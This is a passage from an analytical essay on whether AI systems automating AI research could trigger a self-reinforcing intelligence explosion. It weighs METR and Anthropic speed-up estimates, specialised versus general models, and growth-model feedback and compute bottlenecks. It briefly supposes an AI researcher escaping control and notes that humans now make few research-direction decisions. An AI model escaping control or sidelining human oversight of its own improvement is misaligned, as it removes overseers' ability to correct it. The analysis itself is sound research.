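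Other reasonable ways of calculating the estimate give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was. Or the other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is the better guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump on an otherwise steady trend, but that the unreleased ones make it look like a real change of pace.

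METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls the guess substantially uncertain. If that figure is right and the causes simply add up, progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. However, METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

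Readers can't check that 80 per cent because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR disclosed this and added that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic removed that analysis too. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors, which is plausible and is also what one would expect if the methods work.

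Anthropic's own estimates are similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

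Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers must have sped up far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold, since their labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. One year's doubling can't show whether a gain of that kind feeds on itself, which depends on how strong the feedback is. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the work gets done faster. Anthropic now has a great many agents working around the clock, which could have that effect.

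METR's finding also fits the failures described earlier better than one might expect. Its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and engineering was the part of research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do alone. At Anthropic, people can still abandon a bad direction. According to The Decoder, the company says humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that figure counts all decisions equally. The agents in the six-day projects made nearly every decision themselves, and a few early ones ruined both papers.

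Progress on public models is consistent with the inside view, though this may be weak evidence for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest tests of skills relevant to AI research and warn that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### General models in a narrow job

Every system in these studies ran on a general language model, trained on text from many fields besides AI, so a narrow AI researcher has never been tested. The studies do show where the general systems got stuck, and in no case does the cause seem to have been too little knowledge of another field. Fable 5 couldn't get a published method to work, and the NeurIPS agents gave up on good ideas after poor experiments.

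Breadth may still have helped these agents, since a system won't fail for lack of abilities it already has. The agents in the six-day projects searched the web, collected their reviews from an email account and repaired rented machines in ways no manual had described. They also wrote English, though not very well. Even a narrow researcher would need some of these skills, and it's hard to say how much the others depend on broad training.

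AIDE² comes closest to separating research skill from general ability. The language model in the inner loop stayed the same for the whole run, so the agent became a better researcher without learning any new facts about the world. That model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which is cheap. Srikanth and colleagues had tried more expensive models on the same tasks, but with the same budget, none did better than Flash, which could make more attempts. However, Gemini 3 Flash itself has broad abilities, and the agent that wrote the improvements ran on Claude Opus 4.7, whose abilities are broader still.

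Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 shows that a company can offer a model that is good at most things and deliberately poor at AI research. It does not show that building a model that is good only at AI research is just as easy. Anthropic may only have stopped the model from using an ability it still has, and removing research skill from a broad model is a different problem from building research skill without the breadth.

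The agents' failures at judging a long project are the most relevant to the question, because they could support either answer. If knowing when to start over is a general ability that a model learns from many kinds of work, a system trained only on machine learning might never acquire it. If it comes mostly from seeing thousands of research projects succeed and fail, an AI company has the records to teach it. To find out, somebody would have to train two models with the same computing budget, one on a broad range of data and one almost entirely on code, mathematics and machine learning, and give both the same six days to work on a project.

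## Whether specialised systems outperform general ones

No company has published a comparison of specialised and general systems. But researchers built narrow tools for designing AI long before language models could write code, and some worked well without starting a chain of improvements.

### Automated design before language models

Neural architecture search automates one part of an AI researcher's job, choosing the structure of a network. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace the idea to the late 1980s, but it became popular only after a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. More than 1,000 papers on it then appeared in about two years.

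People first define a search space, the set of networks the search program may choose from. The program picks candidates from it, for example by altering the best ones found so far. Fully training every candidate would take too much computation, so most methods use a quicker way to estimate how good each one would be. In the most popular kind of search, the program designs only a small block, and the full network is many copies of that block in a fixed arrangement. Even so, NASNet, a well-known search space for image recognition, contains about 10³⁵ networks.

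White and colleagues report that neural architecture search beats the best human designs on many tasks, notably ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But Li (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking networks at random, and stopping the unpromising runs early, did at least as well as a leading search method called ENAS. Much of the success must therefore come from the search space, which people designed. White and colleagues note that a small space of hand-picked options makes good networks easy to find but a truly new one less likely. Many popular spaces copied features of the best human designs. Human researchers at Google designed the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, in 2017, the year the search boom began.

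In Chalmers's terms, most of these searches raised H and left G unchanged. A better image classifier can't design networks, so the gain stopped with the classifier. Searches for better language models come closer to a loop, and *Primer* (2021) describes one that found several changes to the Transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested one of these changes alongside 18 others, most of them human inventions. They trained every version at 1.2 billion weights, with the same data and settings. The unchanged network averaged 48.3 per cent on 12 tests, and the version with Primer's change averaged 48.8 per cent. Half a point is more than chance usually produces in one comparison, but with 19 comparisons a few gains of that size will occur by chance. Only two of the 19 changes passed a test that allowed for this, and one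 of the two failed to train at 3 billion weights. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reached much the same conclusion about an older set of changes.

Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each change, which may have hidden some real gains. Even so, the study suggests that small changes to a good design rarely help much, and that a search for them will often pick up noise rather than real progress. Loss is also an unreliable guide here, as one change raised it by only 2.4 per cent but cut test accuracy by 16 percentage points.

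Lambert was a doctoral student during the boom. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he recalls immense hype around automated machine learning, the wider field that includes architecture search, and says it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more, and there is good reason to agree. The language model inside AlphaEvolve can propose any program it is able to write, instead of choosing from a menu. Its broad training replaces the hand-made search space and doesn't have the same limits.

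### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems, one specialised and two general. The first, o1, was a general model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI built the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It trained o1 further on hard programming problems and added a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The third, o3, was o1's general successor and used no procedure designed for programming contests.

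For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, along with inputs to test them on. Software then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, scored each group, and submitted up to 50 programs, the same limit that human contestants had.

Specialising helped a great deal at first, but o3 later did better than the specialised system, o1-ioi. On CodeForces, a contest website that rates its competitors, o1 was rated 1673 (89th percentile). The extra training raised this to 1807 (93rd percentile) and the full procedure to 2214 (98th). An early version of o3 then reached 2724 (99.8th). At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 (49th percentile). When OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. Like o1-ioi, o3 submitted 50 programs per problem, but it chose them from about 1,000 by a simple rule, taking the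 ones it had spent the most computation on.

o3 used some of the techniques that the engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs, although nobody had designed that step for it.

The comparison shows that a large advantage from hand-made specialisation lasted about one generation. It isn't a fair test of narrow systems against broad ones, because o3 had far more training compute than o1, and o1-ioi started as a general model and kept that model's knowledge. Hand-made methods can still help a developer whose model is behind the leaders. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a similar system that generates, groups and ranks programs using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The system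 reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems.

### Mathematics

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and learned by attempting a very large number of problems. In July 2024, it and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some of the solutions took up to three days.

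In July 2025, two general models, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and reached the gold-medal score. They read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limits. Google had prepared its model with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. In 2026 general models moved on to research mathematics. Pachocki ties that progress to falling pretraining loss, which would make general pretraining an important cause.

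Both contests had reliable scoring, which should suit specialists best. The general models still overtook the specialists, but only after intensive training on that type of problem. The evidence therefore favours combining broad knowledge with concentrated practice, but it doesn't show how much the broad knowledge contributed.

### What broad training adds

An AI researcher would probably benefit from knowing about other subjects. Research papers are written in English and assume a lot of background knowledge. Some important methods also came from outside the field. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, grew out of an idea in statistical physics, and reinforcement learning draws heavily on the psychology of animal learning. These examples are a reason to know physics, mathematics and some psychology, but a weaker reason to know less related subjects such as contract law.

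The most direct evidence comes from developers who trained the same network with and without general training first. *Code Llama* (2023) describes a coding model that Meta made from Llama 2, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text), of which only 80 billion were code. Meta trained it on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. An identical network trained from scratch on only those 500 billion tokens finished at the level Code Llama had reached about halfway through them. The general training had about the same effect as 240 billion tokens of mostly code.

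That benefit is large, but training a general model first is inefficient for anyone who wants only a coding model, because the 2 trillion general tokens required about eight times as much training as they saved. It made sense for Meta because Llama 2 already existed, and it would also make sense for a developer that had run out of good code to train on.

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by subject. They trained one model on all the text for a while, then made 16 copies and trained each on one group. For models with 1.3 billion weights and a total budget of 720 billion tokens across both stages, the best split was 340 billion for the shared stage and about 24 billion for each specialist. The specialists were then about 9 per cent better at predicting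 specialised text, including code, law and medicine, than a single model trained on everything with the whole budget.

Specialists that skipped the shared stage did much worse at that size. They did better only in the smallest models, with about 125 million weights, which needed little text to train. Larger models needed more general training before specialising helped. As the total amount of training grew, the best amount of general training also rose, but it made up a smaller share of the total. All these models were tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds for large ones, the most efficient way to build a very good AI researcher is to start with a broad model and specialise it later.

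Seto and colleagues add that a developer who cares about only one subject should train on it until the data run out. The amount of good text about machine learning therefore matters a lot, and AI companies are well placed to produce more of it.

It may also be better to include the specialised subject from the start of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that, for a model with about a billion weights, devoting a few per cent of the pretraining text to the target subject and then training further on it worked better than adding the subject only at the end. It also worked better than making the general model larger or training it for longer. At a 5 per cent share, the model was trained on each specialised document about 33 times.

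Specialising a model's training can weaken it at other tasks. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) compares models of equal size trained on different mixtures of code and ordinary language. More code raised scores on the tasks that models did best, but it could harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and on tasks that required factual knowledge. Some of that loss might not matter for a system that only does AI research.

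Results from medicine suggest that specialising a finished model doesn't always improve it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model understood medical jargon less well than the general version, and was more often overconfident about it. The extra training seems to have put too much emphasis on a few parts of the network that respond to jargon, without reorganising what the model knew. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared models that interpret medical images. Before any further training, the specialists were slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. After a little medical training, the general models did slightly better than the specialists on types of image they hadn't trained on, but that difference wasn't significant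 either.

Specialising can do better than this. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model more training on German medical text. Its win rate against a general model more than three times its size rose about 3.5-fold, though it also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. A small specialist can therefore close some of the gap with a larger generalist, which would help an AI company if running its research agents took up a large share of its chips.

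A company might also train a model broadly and then keep only the parts it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The experts don't usually divide up by subject, so removing most of them greatly reduces the model's accuracy. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, made all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts then came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code, although nobody had labelled the documents. On a given subject, the model lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy when it kept a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when it kept an eighth, while an ordinary model lost 10 and 15 points. The complete model, which had 14 billion weights, did slightly worse than the ordinary one on a mathematics test. But the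 results suggest that an AI researcher could get the broad training it needs and still run as a narrow system.

### Leaving a subject out

A narrow AI research system could also be a general model with certain capabilities left out. Safety researchers have tested how well this works because they want models that can't help anyone make weapons.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text, using the same total number of tokens. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and scored at the level of random guessing when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They showed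 no clear loss on a test of 53 subjects outside biology. Further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material did not restore the knowledge.

Filtering individual tokens is more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the reduction was only about 30-fold. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which matters for using it on leading models.

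These experiments removed one subject and kept the rest, whereas a strictly narrow AI researcher would be trained without nearly all of them. Losing 8 per cent of the documents is very different from losing 90 per cent. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested much heavier filtering on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their strictest filter kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. Small models learned more from filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough learned more from the unfiltered text than from the output of any of the five filters. Large models also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token archive could become the best choice once training uses about 10³⁰ calculations.

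They were filtering for quality and mostly judged models by how well they predicted general text, which a specialised AI researcher has little need to do. A model trained only on excellent material about programming and mathematics might still be the better researcher. However, a company with more chips than good text has a reason to use all the text it can get.

None of the subject-filtering results suggests that ignorance of one field makes a model better at another. Companies are therefore unlikely to leave subjects out to get a stronger AI researcher, but they might do it for safety. An AI researcher that never learned about pathogens would be less dangerous if someone stole it or it escaped control. This protection is limited, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage, so a system that could search the web could look up what it had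 never learned.

### Where specialists still lead

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, won a 2020 contest by a wide margin, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out. Its designers built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network, and they could compare each prediction with a measured shape.

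AI research as a whole is unlike protein folding because its raw materials are code, papers and records of experiments, which language models handle best. But predicting the results of experiments may be more like it. A company that has run many thousands of experiments has the settings and result of each, and could train a specialised program on them to predict how new ones will turn out. Chen and colleagues suggested something similar as a way to train research taste. A general agent could consult such a program as a tool, much as Drexler's services would consult one another.

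### What the companies are building

The leading companies are building general models and training them heavily on programming and research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had developed an automated "research intern", an intermediate goal in its plan to build an AI researcher. OpenAI said the system can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

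By mid-August, these agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices. Research code was the largest category of use in January, and their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs has grown quickly since. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what the agents write. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change, from early chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files.

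Research ability might now matter more to these companies than sales. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) quotes in its introduction a second-hand report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called research ability the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. If that's accurate, OpenAI's models may become more lopsided towards research. But the company still has to pay for its chips, and a broad model can both earn money and do research. Separate models would also need separate training runs.

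### Lambert's argument

In April 2025, Lambert argued in Interconnects that this kind of training produces broad rather than narrow intelligence. He wrote that AI was getting better at many tasks without becoming superhuman at a few, and he saw no sign of language models following AlphaGo's path. AlphaGo only had to play Go, whereas language models work in settings so complicated that they get only a weak signal about how to improve. He thought that AI researchers solve a field when they concentrate on it, and that improvement seldom spreads to other fields by accident. He expected a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration.

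A reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied below the article that *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, already allowed for messy research. *AI 2027* predicted that perfect coding agents would make research about five times faster, and that people working without AI would then need roughly five more years to build a system that beat them at research as a whole. It expected the biggest gains only after that second step. The reader thought fivefold was too high for coding agents and guessed threefold. So the two sides agreed that coding alone wouldn't be enough, and disagreed mostly about how long the next step would take.

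Lambert was right that one line of general models would improve across many fields, but his doubts about how deep they could go in one subject look weaker after the results of 2026. He had thought it unlikely that ordinary heavy users would ever benefit from a model that solved extremely abstract mathematics problems, and he suspected that practice on known problems was as likely to narrow a model's abilities as to produce scientific insight. About a year later, general models were doing groundbreaking mathematics. His explanation of AlphaGo fits this better than his prediction did, because a proof is either right or wrong, just as a game of Go is either won or lost. He seems to have missed that a broad model could go that deep in one subject while staying broad.

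In March 2026, Lambert predicted that the year would feel like a huge step but that progress would still look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. He also expected no obvious acceleration, and METR's findings at Anthropic count against that, at least for one company.

By then he had a more specific objection, that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower one score, he argued, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging anything else. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. The agents' failures on open-ended projects support his view, since the agents did the engineering well but made poor choices.

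Anthropic's experiments on faulty behaviour are a closer test of this objection, and they support Lambert only in part. The agents improved on several tests at once, but the attempt to correct all ten faults together fell a little short of the company's full training process. On Lambert's account, closing that last small gap could be most of the work.

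## How strong the feedback is, and what compute and missing skills do to it

If most of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last few per cent, as Lambert argues, each further gain takes more work than the one before. The same tends to happen in whole fields as researchers use up the easier ideas. AI systems that do research have the opposite effect, because every improvement in them adds to the research effort. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two effects.

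### The growth model

In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to E^λ × A^(−β), where E is research effort. A doubles whenever developers can reach the same performance with half the computation.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and constant effort, progress slows by about 29 per cent each time A doubles. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

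The economist Charles Jones devised the model in 1995 for whole economies, where people do the research. If the number of researchers stops growing, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly, so steady growth in A requires steady growth in E.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort E is proportional to software efficiency A. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

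With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 11 per cent more if r is 0.8. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At r = 1.2, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take seven and a half months, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 15 months. At r = 0.8, the same thousandfold gain takes about 17 months. So an r a little below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows very fast progress for a while.

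This model includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion. The paper treats it as something of a lower limit, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### The objection from diminishing returns

A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas run out faster than research can speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement has required ever more research effort, so it may seem odd to expect AI research to accelerate.

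The usual reply is that in those industries, such as wheat breeding, the product added little to the research effort, whereas a better AI researcher adds to it directly. The model already includes diminishing returns as β, so their existence alone doesn't show that they outweigh the feedback.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simple case. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so there are then two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also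 takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter and, in theory, all of them together take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

The objection therefore depends on the value of r. It holds if r is below 1, and it will eventually hold even if r starts higher, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best performance possible on a fixed stock of chips.

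### Estimates of r

When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson used estimates of this kind from Epoch AI. They gave the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, which had a central value of 1.4 and a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

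They then adjusted the figure twice. These estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining and leave out new abilities altogether. Allowing for both, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. But some of the progress must have come from researchers' fast-growing stock of chips, so they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock.

Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold of 1. The data are weak too. Most of the estimates measure effort by the number of researchers or papers in a field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, the technique of adding a layer's input back to its output came into language models from image recognition, so counting only the papers on language misses some of the effort that went into language models. If the wider research world grew more slowly than the field, the true r is higher than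 the estimate. The estimates could also be too high, because the calculations assume that software improved at a constant rate when only the average is known. Eth and Davidson note that the image-recognition figure measures how efficiently people can train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate them.

The model may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists fitted it to research forces that grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply the research force thousands of times within a few years.

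### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback while people are still part of it. They split the loop into three steps: better algorithms produce a more capable model, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. If the strengths of the three steps multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even without additional people or chips.

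There are rough numbers for two steps of the feedback loop. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes the returns to research about 1. Models have gained about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, each time the effective computation used in training doubled. On these numbers, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles the research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort for every point.

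For the remaining step, they had to rely on self-reports from Anthropic's engineers, who estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's own tasks speed up more than research as a whole does.

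Naam is more pessimistic. He writes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, and he bases his chart of its strength on Cunningham and colleagues' model. A lower estimate of the productivity gain is enough to produce a gap of about that size. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which, spread over the same 16 points, makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

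The calculation is just as sensitive to the pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which all algorithmic improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research inputs only triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated returns.

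The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the effect was rising, so a one-point gain probably adds more to research now than it did when models could only complete lines of code. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say an acceleration could die out because of limits on data, limits on chips, or skills that apply only to some algorithms, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

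Their model separates the abilities that help improve algorithms from those useful in the wider economy, and only the first kind appears in the condition for acceleration. A narrow AI researcher's ignorance of medicine therefore wouldn't weaken the feedback loop, but lacking a skill needed for research would.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In AI research, the number is χa/σ. Here a is how much a gain in research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, review and training into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets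 harder.

A missing skill lowers χ, the share of the potential improvement that gets through. If a is 1.5 times σ, gains amplify themselves only when χ is above two thirds. An AI system that excels at research could fall short of that if its results wait months for human approval or fail when engineers try them in a large training run.

In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, an observer can infer very little about the reproduction number from the pace of progress, because more money and researchers speed everything up without changing whether gains amplify. So Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with a number above or below 1. A process that has just passed 1 would also look like ordinary acceleration for some time. Even when the number is far above 1, a gain can grow by at most that factor in each development cycle, however many researchers there are. With a reproduction number of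 1.5 and two cycles a year, a gain would grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

Burtsev's simulations are illustrations, because nobody has measured his three quantities. In one, the number never passes 1, but the feedback still shortens the wait for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. In another, the number rises slightly above 1 for a while, then falls back as the current methods near their limit. That phase still cuts the wait for human-level AI from 24 years to about 13. A new kind of architecture could start another such phase.

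He also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools or departing staff. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1. An estimate for a single company, such as the one for Anthropic, can therefore understate the feedback in the industry.

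### What a missing skill costs

A narrow AI researcher might be superhuman at nearly all of AI research and still lack one skill the work needs. As with Drexler's tools, doing 90 per cent of the work instantly makes research at most ten times faster, and doing 99 per cent instantly makes it at most 100 times faster. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

Even a limit of ten breaks the feedback, because once the system does its share instantly, improving it further no longer raises E. Ten times as much research also doesn't produce ten times as much progress. With λ = 0.6, progress is about four times as fast. If β is 0.5, it then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old pace once A has risen 16-fold. If A was tripling each year before the speedup, that gain would take about 16 months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. The same values of λ and β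 gave an explosion when AI did everything.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit inside the model being trained. As with the matrix routine that AlphaEvolve sped up, eliminating the computation in one step of training saves only that step's share of the total. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Chip code that already runs at half the hardware's top speed can become at most twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, so early gains may come in bursts and then stall.

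The main reply is that people can reorganise the work. In ordinary industries, a scarce input tends to limit output less over the long run than in the short run. Charles Jones has proposed that this happens because firms eventually invent methods that use more of whatever has become plentiful. In AI research, a company could choose projects that need little of the missing skill. If it cut the human share of the work from 10 per cent to 5, the limit on the speedup would double from 10 times to 20, and hiring twice as many people for that share would double it again. A company might also make up for the missing skill with many cheap attempts, which made a good first idea unnecessary in Anthropic's experiments.

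How well quantity can make up for a missing skill depends on the skill. It can't easily replace the ability to tell whether a surprising result is real, because every way of improving a model ends with somebody judging whether it is better. The agents in the six-day projects were weakest at this kind of judgement, and reorganising the work around that weakness would mean giving the judgement back to people.

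Enough researchers with all the right skills may still not produce an explosion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) disputes the usual model's assumption that doubling the researchers always speeds progress by the same factor. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test the changes in sequence. He proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results. If these improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, there is no explosion and growth settles at a faster steady rate.

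Copies of one AI researcher should be easier to coordinate than people, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to speed up NanoGPT training, to see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A shortage of chips can limit research in the same way as a missing skill. How much it does depends on how easily clever researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows the factor by which research output rises as labour grows, assuming labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed.

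| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The elasticity has little effect on the first column of results but almost entirely determines the last. Evidence from the early stages of automation would therefore be a poor guide to whether a shortage of chips later limits the process.

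Erdil and Barnett used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, when they argued against expecting most of AI's value to come from research. They concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. The growth model can produce a similar result. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, five times the research output makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, and that speed-up is gone after a sevenfold improvement.

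Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute easy to replace.

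They then replaced each company's raw computing power with the number of near-full-size experiments it could run, because such experiments need more computation as models grow. This changed the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

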